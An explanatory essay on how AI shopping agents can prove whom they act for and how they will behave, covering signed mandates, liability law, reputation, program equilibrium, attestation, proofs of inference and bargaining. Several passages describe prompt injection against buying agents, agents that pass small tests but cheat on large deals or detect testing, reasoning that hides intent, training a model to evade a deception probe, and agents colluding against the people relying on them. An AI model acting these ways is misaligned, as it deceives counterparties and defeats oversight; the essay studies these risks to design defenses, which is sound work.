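A buyer who can't predict how the seller's agent will behave may still be able to find out whom it works for. The buyer could then take a dishonest seller to court or warn other buyers. A seller who knows this has a reason to deliver, even to a stranger. But the agent first has to prove that it acts for a particular person or company, and saying so isn't enough, because a dishonest agent could make the same claim.

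### How a signed mandate works

A mandate is a signed statement of what an agent may agree to for its principal. The signature depends on a pair of numbers called keys. The principal keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key. Software combines the private key with the mandate to produce the signature, which anyone can check with the public key. The check fails if somebody has changed even one digit of the mandate, and nobody should be able to produce a valid signature without the private key.

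South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose adding agents to OpenID Connect, a common system for logging in to one website with an account from another. The company that runs the login would vouch for the user, and a separate record would describe the agent. The user would sign a delegation token that links the user to the agent and states what the agent may do and until when. Many agents now act as if they were their users, for instance by operating a website through a browser. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) argues that this makes it hard to hold anyone accountable, whereas a token naming both the user and the agent leaves a clear record.

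Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, applies the same idea to shopping. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how an agent can buy something while its user is away. In the pay-first example, it would work roughly like this:

1. **The buyer sets limits.** The buyer's agent drafts an "open" mandate, which might allow it to spend up to 100 euros on one item. The buyer reads and approves it on a screen that runs without a language model, so a confused or hijacked model can't change what the buyer sees.
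2. **The mandate names the agent's key.** The agent has its own pair of keys, and the mandate contains the public one. A thief who copies the mandate can't use it without the agent's private key.
3. **The seller signs an offer.** It lists the item and the price.
4. **The agent accepts.** It signs a "closed" mandate containing a hash of the offer, which is a short code that would change if anyone altered the text.
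5. **The seller checks everything.** Ordinary software, rather than a language model, checks the signatures and the hash and compares the offer with each limit. The buyer's payment provider makes similar checks on a linked payment mandate before it releases a means of payment.
6. **Both sides keep receipts.** The seller and its payment processor return signed receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

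These checks limit the damage from prompt injection. If planted text causes the buyer's agent to try to pay 150 euros, the payment provider's software will detect that the buyer approved only 100. But it won't detect that somebody has talked the agent into paying 100 euros for something worth 60.

The limits also have to be precise enough for software to check. South and colleagues consider ordinary language too ambiguous to rely on alone. They suggest a language model could turn a user's instructions into formal rules, which the user would then approve. An instruction like "avoid sellers who seem dishonest" is much harder to turn into a formal rule than "no more than 100 euros".

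### Expiry, cancellation and reuse

A principal may change their mind after signing. AP2 recommends giving each open mandate the shortest life that lets the agent finish its task, but it gives no procedure for canceling one early. The token that South and colleagues propose can include a web address where others can check whether the user has withdrawn it. This protects the principal only if the counterparty checks at the right moment. A seller who checked at 11:55 will miss a cancellation at noon and may accept the order at 12:05. *Provable Authority* (2026) therefore proposes checking an agent's authority each time someone relies on it.

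An agent can also use a valid mandate too often. Under AP2's rules, it may present an open mandate again only after receiving a rejection, but a faulty or hijacked agent might break this rule. It could show a 100-euro mandate to ten sellers at once, and each would find it valid. A payment provider that handles all ten payments could notice, but supply contracts with payment due next month may have no such common checkpoint. *Provable Authority* proposes one that would reserve the value of each deal against a total limit, then issue a credential that works only once.

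Trust is harder to establish when agents hire other agents. For example, a buyer's agent might hand a hotel booking to a specialist agent, and the AP2 specification doesn't cover this kind of delegation. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes credentials that stop an agent from passing on more authority than it has, but no standard format exists for recording a chain of delegation. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a project at the US standards institute NIST regards this as a gap that blocks companies from adopting agents.

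### What a signature leaves open

AP2's mandates mainly protect sellers and payment companies from a buyer who later denies placing the order. A buyer who pays first worries instead that the seller won't deliver. The most useful document for that buyer is the seller's signed offer, which shows what the seller agreed to supply and at what price, but not that the seller has the goods or will ship them. A cheat can sign an offer as easily as an honest seller can, so the buyer's estimate should stay at 60% unless being identifiable changes what the seller does.

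It may not even be clear who signed. Fisher and McCormack (2026), in *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce*, point out that a signature proves which key signed a document, but not that the key belongs to a particular finance director at a particular company. Somebody else has to vouch for that, such as a bank, a company register or an employer. The buyer also needs to know that this person may sign for the company. Fraudsters who pose as executives or suppliers by e-mail exploit exactly this gap, and Fisher and McCormack cite FBI figures that put reported US losses at more than $2.9 billion a year. (Fisher runs a company called Integra Ledger and McCormack runs the American Arbitration Association, so both have a commercial interest in how agents prove identity and settle disputes.)

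### The December 2026 cryptography warning

Mandates are useful only as long as nobody can forge the signatures on them. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found that some of the cryptography used to secure the internet is weaker than people had thought. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so they have always been there. The companies said the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies told the US government and are keeping their methods secret. They had planned to move their own systems to the new standards over several years, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027.

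The announcement doesn't name the algorithms, so it is unclear whether agents' mandates are at risk. AP2 gives ECDSA, an older signature method based on elliptic curves, as an example of a suitable algorithm, and an AP2 sample mandate contains an elliptic-curve key. The post-quantum standards include neither ECDSA nor elliptic-curve keys.

Anyone who learned to forge such signatures could order goods in a buyer's name or make offers in a seller's. Genuine signatures would also become weaker evidence, because a seller who regretted a deal could claim that someone had forged their signature. Forgery is less of a risk for a mandate that expires within hours than for a five-year supply contract, whose signature has to stay convincing until after the last delivery.

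The obvious response is to switch to the new standards, and eight technology companies, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, supported a faster switch in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). But new methods can also have weaknesses. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an AI-assisted attack that significantly weakens HAWK, another signature method designed to resist quantum computers. HAWK is not one of the NIST standards, and the attack affected no systems in use.

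### When does an agent's agreement bind its principal?

A genuine signature can identify a person or company, but the law determines what they are responsible for. When a human agent makes an agreement, it generally binds the principal (the person or company the agent represents) if the principal authorized it. Even without authorization, the agreement is often binding if the principal gave the other side good reason to believe the agent had permission. For example, a shop may have to honor a discount that a sales assistant had no right to offer. These rules developed for agents who are people or companies, not for AI systems.

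UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, addressed part of this problem in 2024 with its Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for national legislation. The text and guide (UNCITRAL, 2025) treat an automated system as a tool with no will of its own. Under the model law, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed it. The parties can agree in advance on how to attribute the system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected.

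To identify that person, the guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. It will usually be the principal rather than the company that developed the model, although the principal may still have a claim against the developer. The Model Law does not determine who owes damages or replace the existing law of agency.

In the Stanford HAI example, an iPhone buyer's agent went over a $500 budget and agreed to pay $900. Under the basic rule, the agreement counts as the buyer's. An optional article would stop the seller from relying on it if the buyer could not reasonably have expected the agent to do this, and the seller knew, or should have known, that the buyer did not expect it. The buyer would probably fail to meet the second condition, because $900 is an ordinary price for the phone and the seller had no way of knowing about the limit.

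A signed mandate could change that result. If the seller's software had received a mandate with a $500 limit, the seller could hardly claim not to have known about the limit. A seller who had used prompt injection to get the higher price would have an even weaker case. With a mandate, the software should reject a deal above the limit, and if it doesn't, the buyer has grounds to get out of the deal.

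The Model Law has no force until a country enacts it. In September, UNCITRAL (2026) published an overview of model laws and the countries that have adopted them. It has no column for this Model Law, which suggests that no country had yet reported enacting it.

In the meantime, businesses can write similar rules into their own contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft that the European Law Institute has not yet adopted, offers a choice of clauses. Under one option, a party is not responsible for actions outside the limits written into the contract. Another option uses the limits that the party set in its own system. This is riskier for the counterparty, who may not see those settings until the party cites them to get out of a bad deal. One version of the terms reduces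 this risk by requiring prompt notice, so a party that waits to see whether prices move in its favor remains bound.

Clear liability deters cheating only if the seller expects the buyer to act on it. In the pay-first example, a seller who has the goods gains 80 euros more by cheating than by delivering. If a buyer who wins in court gets the 100 euros back and the seller also has to pay 50 euros in costs, cheating is unprofitable when the chance that the buyer sues and wins is above 80/150, or about 53%. But few buyers would spend 300 euros on a cross-border claim for 100, and the seller knows it. The law protects a 100,000-euro supply contract much better, because a claim of that size is worth pursuing.

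### How repeated dealing rewards honesty

Reputation costs less to use than a court because buyers only have to take their business elsewhere. Suppose they buy from a seller until it cheats once, and never buy from it again. Let *w* be the weight the seller gives to the next deal compared with the present one. It is less than 1 because the next deal comes later and may never happen. An honest seller who earns 20 euros per deal can expect

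20 + 20*w* + 20*w*² + … = 20/(1 − *w*).

A seller who cheats gains 100 euros once. Honest dealing earns 20/(1 − *w*) euros in total, so it pays at least as well if *w* is 0.8 or more. If the seller doesn't mind waiting, each deal must therefore have at least an 80% chance of leading to another.

More generally, *w* must be at least the cost of delivery divided by the price. If competition pushes the price down from 100 euros to 85, the minimum rises from 0.8 to 0.94, because the seller now earns only 5 euros from an honest deal but can still steal 85. Agents that search the whole market for the lowest price could therefore weaken sellers' reason to be honest.

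A history of small deals also gives little protection in a large one. If a seller earns 200 euros a day and values each day's income 1% less than the previous day's, the business is worth 20,000 euros to the seller. If agents place 1,000 orders at 100 euros each before anyone notices that nothing has arrived, the seller can take 100,000 euros and close.

### When a new name costs nothing

These calculations assume that a cheat loses its future sales. But if it can start again under a new name, and buyers treat newcomers like everybody else, it can steal 100 euros in every round instead of earning 20. Cheating is then more profitable than honesty, whatever the value of *w*.

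In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001), Friedman and Resnick studied cooperation among people who can change their names freely. They showed that widespread cooperation is still possible if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting worse treatment until they have established themselves. They also proved that no other stable arrangement produces much more cooperation in a large group whose members come and go and occasionally make mistakes. The drawback is that honest newcomers are treated worse too.

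In the pay-first example, the dues could take the form of a fee for each new name. An established seller who cheats gains 80 euros now but has to pay the fee in the next round. Cheating is unprofitable if the fee is at least 80/*w*, which is about 89 euros when *w* is 0.9. An honest newcomer, who can expect to earn 200 euros in total, can afford that. When *w* is 0.8, the fee has to be 100 euros, which is everything the newcomer expects to earn. A swindler with nothing to ship makes 100 euros under each name, so keeping one out takes a fee of at least 100 euros in either case. (A bond would spare honest newcomers most of this cost, because they would get it back.)

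Friedman and Resnick also considered names that are free but impossible to replace. Each person would get only one pseudonym in each market, and encryption could keep it separate from their real name. Buyers could then follow a seller's conduct without knowing the seller's real name.

A simpler method is to link each agent to something its principal can't easily replace, such as a bank account or a registered company. Fisher and McCormack note that the payment method often determines whether this link exists. Payment companies such as Stripe check identities, but if an agent uses only a cryptocurrency wallet, the buyer may have nobody to pursue.

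### What is a good record worth?

For *The Value of Reputation on eBay* (2006), Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues had an established dealer sell matched lots of vintage postcards, some under the dealer's usual name and some under new names. Buyers were willing to pay more for lots sold under the established name, by 8.1% of the selling price. In a smaller experiment with new sellers, one or two negative ratings did not affect what buyers would pay.

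On a 100-euro item, that premium would be about 8.1 euros. Suppose a seller who cheats gains 80 euros at once, then starts again under a new name and loses only this premium on each later sale. Honesty then pays only if *w* is at least 0.91, compared with 0.8 when buyers exclude cheats completely, so an established name gives its owner some reason to behave, but not a strong one.

The experiment involved one dealer selling inexpensive collectibles, long before AI agents shopped for people. An agent can read every past review with almost no effort, so bad ratings might influence it more than they influenced eBay's human buyers. A seller could also deceive the agent with fake good ratings.

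### Fake customers and permanent records

A seller could run hundreds of agents that buy from its own shop and leave glowing reviews. Fisher and McCormack warn that agents can create identities and histories in bulk, which used to take enough human effort to deter most fraudsters. Tests meant to keep machines out offer little protection. Fisher and McCormack cite a 2024 ETH Zurich study in which AI models solved Google's reCAPTCHA every time.

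A marketplace can make fake reviews more expensive by accepting reviews only from buyers who have paid. If it charges 5% commission, fifty fake sales at 100 euros each cost the seller 250 euros, because the seller gets the rest of the money back. That would deter a seller hoping to steal 100 euros once, but not one who plans to take payment for 1,000 orders and disappear.

ERC-8004 is a standard meant to give agents a record they can take from one marketplace to another. It runs on Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a shared public ledger that no single company can quietly rewrite. It has separate registries for an agent's identity, its track record, and independent checks of its abilities. It went live in January 2026, so there has been little time to find out whether buyers who use it lose less money.

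The design is limited because it can record fake reviews as permanently as real ones. A cheat could also abandon an agent with bad ratings and register another, unless registration required something scarce. Fisher and McCormack accept that such registries need to be used alongside proof of who authorized an agent.

### Whose reputation counts?

Fisher and McCormack compare a company's agents to doctors in a hospital. The hospital is accountable, but patients still choose among doctors by their specialties and records. The comparison makes sense for skills, such as whether an agent orders the right parts. It makes less sense for honesty, because a company can change an agent's character overnight by editing a text file, which a hospital can't do to a doctor.

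A buyer might look at three different records:

| Whose record? | What it shows | What could make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent's** | How one combination of model, prompt and tools has behaved | A change to any of them |
| **The principal's** | Whether the people in charge have kept their agreements | New owners, financial trouble or a new company name |
| **The model developer's** | Strengths and faults that many users share | A new version, or the principal's instructions |

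A buyer judging whether a seller will deliver should give the most weight to the principal's record. The principal decides whether to ship, keeps the money and writes the agent's prompt. In ContractSim, the prompt strongly affected whether agents kept their contracts. The principal's record also carries over when the agent changes, so the principal can't erase a bad history by switching models. The agent's own record would deserve more weight if the buyer could confirm that the agent hadn't changed, for instance through remote attestation, in which hardware provides evidence of what software it is running.

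Whether buyers can hold the principal responsible depends partly on where the agents meet. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) distinguish between environments where several organizations accept common rules and open ones with no central authority. A marketplace with common rules can require every agent to name its principal, and can ban both if the agent cheats. Nobody has that power on the open internet, and Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the remaining gaps.

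Even a principal's record can pass to a new owner. Someone who buys a company with ten years of good ratings gets the ratings too, and the next customer's agent may see the same name and valid signature, with no sign that anyone new is in charge.

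## Can an agent prove how it will behave?

A buyer who knows who is responsible for an agent knows whom to blame if something goes wrong, but not what the agent will do. Unlike a person's thoughts, a program can be inspected, so a seller could show the buyer the program that will decide whether to ship. This helps only if the buyer can work out what the program will do and knows that the seller is really running it.

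### Programs that read each other

In the prisoner's dilemma with the Amsterdam payoffs, each player gets 8 euros if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 12 euros and the other gets nothing.

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) changed the game so that each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing. One simple program cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it, and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each earns 8. A player who submits anything else earns at most 4, because the other player's program then defects. Neither player can gain by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. The players cooperate without a court, a reputation or any prospect of meeting again.

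Matching programs can also make less equal deals credible, so a credible deal isn't necessarily fair. Tennenholtz proved that they can produce any outcome that gives each player at least the amount the others can't stop that player from getting, which is 4 euros here. For example, both players could submit a program under which the first always cooperates and the second cooperates half the time. The first would then earn an average of 4 euros and the second an average of 10.

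Exact matching is also fragile. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that an extra comment, which doesn't affect what a program does, would make two otherwise identical programs defect against each other. Agents from different companies would almost never match, since they have different prompts, budgets and names.

### Cooperating without an exact match

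A more robust program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how its code is written. It could run the other program and copy its choice, but if both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability *ε*. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would act toward it and copies that action. When two such programs meet, they start a chain of simulations, which ends when a simulated program cooperates unconditionally. If *ε* is 5%, the chain takes 20 steps on average, and each program in it then copies the cooperation of the one it simulated. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

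A player who always defects against this program earns 12 euros with probability *ε* and 4 euros the rest of the time:

12*ε* + 4(1 − *ε*) = 4 + 8*ε*.

This is less than the 8 euros from cooperating as long as *ε* is below one half. At 5%, constant defection earns only 4.40 euros. Cheating some of the time doesn't help either. A program that cooperates with probability *p* earns

4 + 8*ε* + (4 − 8*ε*)*p*,

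which increases with *p* and reaches 8 when *p* is 1.

Another solution is for a program to cooperate only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) introduced this approach. Two such programs can cooperate with each other, even though each appears to need the other's proof first, because of a result from logic called Löb's theorem. Under this theorem, a proof system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself.

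Here, the statement is that both programs cooperate. If it had a proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove that both programs cooperate. Critch showed that the argument still works for programs that only search proofs up to a certain length, provided the limit is high enough. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) later formalized the theory of such limited programs in Lean, software that checks each step of a mathematical proof.

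The two solutions also work with each other. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that a program that simulates its opponent will cooperate with one that looks for proofs, whereas the copy-matching program defects against both. Two companies would therefore not have to agree in advance on which of the two solutions to use.

Both methods are much harder to use with real agents. To simulate the seller's agent, the buyer would need its model and prompt, and the prompt might contain the seller's lowest price. Proofs are hard to find even for ordinary programs. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) calls it hopeless in practice to formally verify an adversary's program. Glass also describes a 2013 tournament in which programs could read each other's code. Analyzing the code worked so badly that the top three places went to programs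 that ignored it and played at random.

### Can language models read each other's programs?

A language model can read a program and judge what it will probably do, without a proof. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested this on 239 programs that people had written for repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the names of the strategies, and 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Newer models would probably do better.

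This is much more informative than a human first impression, which raised the buyer's estimate in the pay-first example from 60% to only 65%. If a model were right about 84% of honest programs and 84% of dishonest ones, a favorable reading would raise the estimate to

(0.60 × 0.84) / (0.60 × 0.84 + 0.40 × 0.16) ≈ 89%.

However, those 239 programs were not written to fool a language model. Programs that involved chance were also harder to predict, and agents that run on language models usually involve chance.

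Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents write programs to play against each other, and told some of the agents to use deception. Between rounds, the agents could read each other's last program and rewrite their own. The deceptive agents wrote programs designed to mislead, but did not earn much more than their opponents. In a simulation where successful types of agent became more common, purely self-interested agents took over in one game, while either cooperative or deceptive agents could become established in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

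Glass wrote strategies in ordinary language instead of code, which is closer to how people instruct agents today. In each round, one player saw the other's strategy and could then split a prize equally or take all of it. Claude Opus 4.6 read both strategies and decided which choice the first player's strategy required. Of the nine strategies, the best was to share with anyone who would share in return. Always taking came last, and always sharing came second to last, partly because three of the seven conditional strategies took the whole prize from a player who shared with everyone.

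Others can misread a strategy written in ordinary language, and an honest player loses out when they do. Glass calculates that, with a prize of 60, losing one share because somebody misread your strategy is about as bad as sharing needlessly with five other players. A seller would therefore want instructions that are easy to understand as well as honest.

In Glass's tournament, the model always applied the strategy the other player had read, but a real seller could publish an honest prompt and run a different one. Duclaux and colleagues note that agents in practice usually know far less about each other, perhaps only that they come from the same company. In their experiments, programs cooperated more when they could learn more about each other.

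Duclaux and colleagues see this partly as a danger, because agents that should be checking each other might cooperate to deceive the people who rely on them. Two sellers' agents could also use open programs to keep prices high. A buyer benefits from being able to inspect a seller's agent, but may not want competing sellers to inspect each other's agents.

### Remote attestation

Remote attestation, which shows a distant party what software a machine is running, relies on a trusted execution environment. This is a protected area of a chip that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the general process. For the seller's agent, it would work roughly like this:

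1. **The seller loads the agent.** Its code, prompt and, if possible, model go into the protected area.
2. **The chip measures what the seller loaded.** It computes a hash of everything in the protected area.
3. **The buyer asks for a report.** The buyer's agent sends a random number, so that the seller can't reuse an old report.
4. **The chip signs the report.** The report contains the hash and the random number, and the chip signs it with a key that traces back to the manufacturer.
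5. **The buyer checks it.** The signature has to be genuine, the random number has to be the one the buyer sent, and the hash has to match software that the buyer or somebody the buyer trusts has examined.

Attestation shows whether anyone has tampered with an agent's software, which a signed mandate can't do. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can have valid credentials, which identify it, while running a compromised model.

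Attestation also takes far less computation than a cryptographic proof of everything the model did. But many agents send their prompts to a model on another company's servers. *VET Your Agent* (2025) explains that attesting such a model would require that company to change how it runs its service, which is usually not feasible for a large provider. In that case, a seller could attest the agent's code and prompt, but not the model.

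An attestation can also go out of date. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a simulated system that compares an agent's model, tools and prompt with approved versions before the agent runs. The system checks only once, when a request enters it, and does not check agents that handle the request later. A buyer who checks the seller's agent on Monday would need to check it again on Friday, after the buyer has already paid.

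The protected hardware also has weaknesses. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes WireTap, an attack that researchers disclosed in September 2025. Using less than $1,000 of equipment, they extracted a signing key from an Intel chip in under 45 minutes, which let them forge the chip's reports. TEE.fail followed a month later and defeated the latest protections from all three major chipmakers, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). The attacker must place a small device between a memory chip and the motherboard and have control of the operating system. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers showed that TEE.fail also breaks attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors, which run many AI models.

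These attacks require physical access to the machine, which makes them difficult for an outsider. But when a buyer asks for proof from a machine the seller owns, the person most likely to tamper with it already has that access.

The WireTap paper recommends that networks stop letting just anyone supply trusted machines. A buyer could similarly insist that the seller's agent run in the data center of a well-known cloud company, which has little to gain from helping a seller steal 100 euros. The buyer would then have to trust the cloud company as well as the chip's manufacturer.

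### Proofs of inference

A proof of inference can show which model produced an answer without relying on special hardware. Inference is the computation that turns a prompt into an answer. The model's provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. After the model answers, the provider produces a proof that running the model with those weights on that prompt gave that answer. Anyone with the commitment can check the proof without having the weights. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it also keeps the weights secret.

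Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces provable inference by contrasting the use of an AI model with meeting a friend. In person, you can see, hear and touch your friend to know who it is, but a person using an AI model has almost no way to tell which model is answering. Anthropic's prototype, FlashProve, addresses this, but it costs 70 to 95 times as much as running the model normally, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

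Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, presents a competing system that takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same model without a proof. Here are published times for it, FlashProve and an older system called zkLLM:

| System | Model size | What the proof covers | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **zkLLM** | 7 billion parameters | One complete run of the model | 388 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
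| **FlashProve** | 401 billion parameters | One token after a prompt of 1,024 tokens | 59 seconds | 21 seconds |
| **Sable** | 32 billion parameters | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 93 seconds | 19 seconds |

(A token is a word or part of one. The zkLLM figures come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and those for FlashProve from *Maverick* (2026). They used different hardware and models, so they don't show which system is fastest. FlashProve is also quicker per proof when it handles many at once.)

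The price may be acceptable for some deals. Solberg estimates that a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, so if the seller's agent needed 20 such proofs during a negotiation, they would cost $1.28. That is affordable on a 100-euro sale if it prevents even a few thefts. Waiting a minute and a half for each message would be harder to accept, though the seller could choose to prove only the final agreement.

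Sable is less suitable for a seller who wants to keep anything secret, because its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg says they would eventually leak a private model's weights. FlashProve keeps the weights secret. In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) aims to hide the prompt and the model's reasoning too, and to work with models as companies normally run them. But one of its proofs, for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds.

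The proofs can also cover less than a buyer might assume. According to Solberg, FlashProve's standard proof checks only one token, and a reply that somebody has cut short still passes. A seller's agent might write "I will ship on Friday if my supplier delivers", and the buyer could receive a valid proof for only "I will ship on Friday". Solberg's system checks where a reply ends, but it works on a simplified version of the model that uses only whole numbers. On one test, this version's most likely next token matched the original's 86.3% of the time. The seller would have to use the simplified version for the deal, and tests of the original might not apply to it.

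Methods that need less computation may be good enough. *Maverick* describes a method in which the buyer's computer checks the model's work as it arrives, and the server only has to run the model. The buyer must store 3.3 gigabytes of data for a model whose weights take up about 400 gigabytes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes revealing the calculations along a path through the model instead of proving every step. The buyer can check these in about 12 milliseconds, but is presumably more likely to miss a small change elsewhere in the model.

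### Knowing the program is not knowing what it will do

Attestation and proofs of inference can show which model and prompt an agent is running, but not whether it will keep a promise. For example, a valid proof that a model wrote "I will ship on Friday" does not show that the agent will do so. Nobody can work out from a language model's billions of weights how it will act in every situation.

Knowing the prompt is still useful if somebody has tested how an agent behaves with it. With attestation, a buyer could check whether the seller's prompt includes an instruction to keep contracts and, if it does, use the 87% delivery rate from the ContractSim example. That figure applies only if the real deal resembles the test and the attested agent, rather than a person at the warehouse, decides whether to ship.

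If the seller doesn't want to reveal the prompt, a tester could examine the agent inside protected hardware, and the chip could sign the results along with a hash of the model and prompt. The buyer would receive a certificate stating, for example, that this exact agent had kept its agreement in 97 of 100 test deals. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) cites earlier work that uses such hardware to certify a model's performance, fairness and safety scores. The same approach could certify how often an agent keeps its agreements.

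Nine tests could be enough for a small purchase. An agent that delivers less than 71% of the time has under a 5% chance of passing nine independent tests in a row, so nine passes would be good evidence that the buyer should pay. By the same standard, it would take 299 passes in a row to show that an agent delivers at least 99% of the time, and almost 3,000 to show 99.9%. Unlike a human negotiator, an agent can run thousands of test deals cheaply.

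It is hard to make the tests representative. A seller could tell an agent to honor every contract below 1,000 euros and steal above that, and the agent would pass any number of 100-euro tests. A more capable model might recognize that it was being tested. A seller could also try dozens of prompts and publish only the certificate for the one that scored best by luck. The buyer should therefore want tests that the seller has neither chosen nor seen in advance, and that include deals as large as the one at hand. The certificate should also report failed attempts.

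*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) describes AEGIS, a system for agents that run on large shared computers. AEGIS attests whether an agent's observed actions stay within the limits of its authorized job, which avoids having to predict behavior from code. This would work well for spotting an agent that opened files outside its job. It is less useful to a buyer who has already paid, because the money is gone by the time anyone observes that the seller's agent has not shipped. To prevent that loss, a monitor would have to block a harmful action before it happened, but failing to ship is a lack of action, so there is nothing to block.

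### Could reasoning work like a face?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. A buyer who could read a seller's reasoning might find a plan to keep the money, much as they might notice a nervous look in person. In ContractSim, researchers used the agents' reasoning to tell deliberate breaches from mistakes. But the agents' partners could not see that reasoning, so the agents had no incentive to hide anything. If buyers began to rely on sellers' reasoning, sellers would try to make it look honest.

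A seller could edit its agent's written reasoning, although attestation or a proof of inference could reveal the change. It is harder to establish that unedited reasoning reflects how the model reached its decision. Evidence from 2026 suggests that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to this as models improve. Newer models solve more hard problems without writing out the steps, and they are better at controlling what their written reasoning shows. A lack of suspicious reasoning is therefore weaker evidence of honesty than it once was.

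The agent reading the evidence can also be at fault. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) studied whether models cooperate more with agents that resemble them. Without information about similarity, all but one of nine models almost always defected in a single prisoner's dilemma. When the researchers gave them a similarity score, six of the models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. An agent might reasonably expect a near-copy of itself to make the same choice.

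But models were poor judges of that similarity. When they read another model's reasoning and rated how similar it was to their own, they consistently rated the similarity as high. They also cooperated more reliably after rating it themselves than after receiving a score from a fixed formula. Claude and Gemini responded even to random scores. An agent that reads its counterparty's reasoning could therefore become more trusting without becoming better informed, as human negotiators can when they build rapport with someone who is lying.

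Another possibility is to monitor the model's internal calculations while it works. Researchers can train a probe, a small program that looks for patterns in these calculations, such as those that tend to appear when the model writes something false. These calculations are the closest equivalent to the facial muscles that Robert Frank thought few people could control, because the model does not choose them the way it chooses its words. In principle, protected hardware could run the probe and give the buyer only the result, so the seller would not have to reveal the model or the prompt.

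A seller who could retrain the model might still train it until the probe found nothing, so an approved model that the seller can't alter would be safer. Even an accurate probe could only show what was happening inside the model when it made the promise. In the high-stakes trust game that Zak and colleagues ran, stress did little to predict which second movers would break their word, perhaps because they had not yet decided to. If an agent sincerely promises on Monday to ship on Friday, the probe may find no sign of deception, but the seller can still replace the agent on Thursday.

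## Can agents share private information without being exploited?

Even a buyer who knows exactly which program is negotiating for the seller has to decide how much to tell it. The pay-first example has so far used a fixed price of 100 euros. If the agents have to agree on a price themselves, each has a reason to hide its principal's limit, which is 140 euros for the buyer and 80 for the seller. A seller who knew the buyer's limit could ask for 139, and a buyer who knew the seller's could offer 81. So the buyer's agent claims it can't go above 90, the seller's agent claims it can't go below 110, and there is no deal if neither backs down.

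### Why worthwhile deals fail

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no set of bargaining rules can fully solve this problem. In their model, a buyer and a seller bargain over one item. Each knows what the item is worth to them, but only the range of values it might have for the other. The ranges overlap, so neither can be sure that a trade would be worthwhile. If both sides may walk away, nobody outside adds money, and each side says whatever serves it best, some worthwhile trades will fail under any rules.

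In the standard example, the buyer's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Let *g* be the gain from a trade, meaning the buyer's value minus the seller's cost. If the two traded whenever *g* was positive, their average gain would be

∫ *g*(1 − *g*) d*g* from 0 to 1 = 1/6.

Under the best possible rules, they trade only if *g* is at least 1/4, which gives

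∫ *g*(1 − *g*) d*g* from 1/4 to 1 = 9/64.

That is about 84% of the possible gain. The lost deals are the less valuable ones, but they make up 44% of all worthwhile trades. With values from 0 to 100 euros, the averages are:

| When the two sides trade | Average gain | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Whenever the buyer's value is higher** | 16.7 euros | 100% |
| **Under the best possible rules** | 14.1 euros | 84% |
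| **At a fixed price of 50 euros, if both accept** | 12.5 euros | 75% |

A simple procedure can reach the 84%. Both sides name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. A seller with a cost of 40 euros does best to ask for 51.67, and a buyer with a value of 60 does best to offer 48.33. Because each exaggerates by 11.67 euros, they don't trade and miss a gain of 20 euros.

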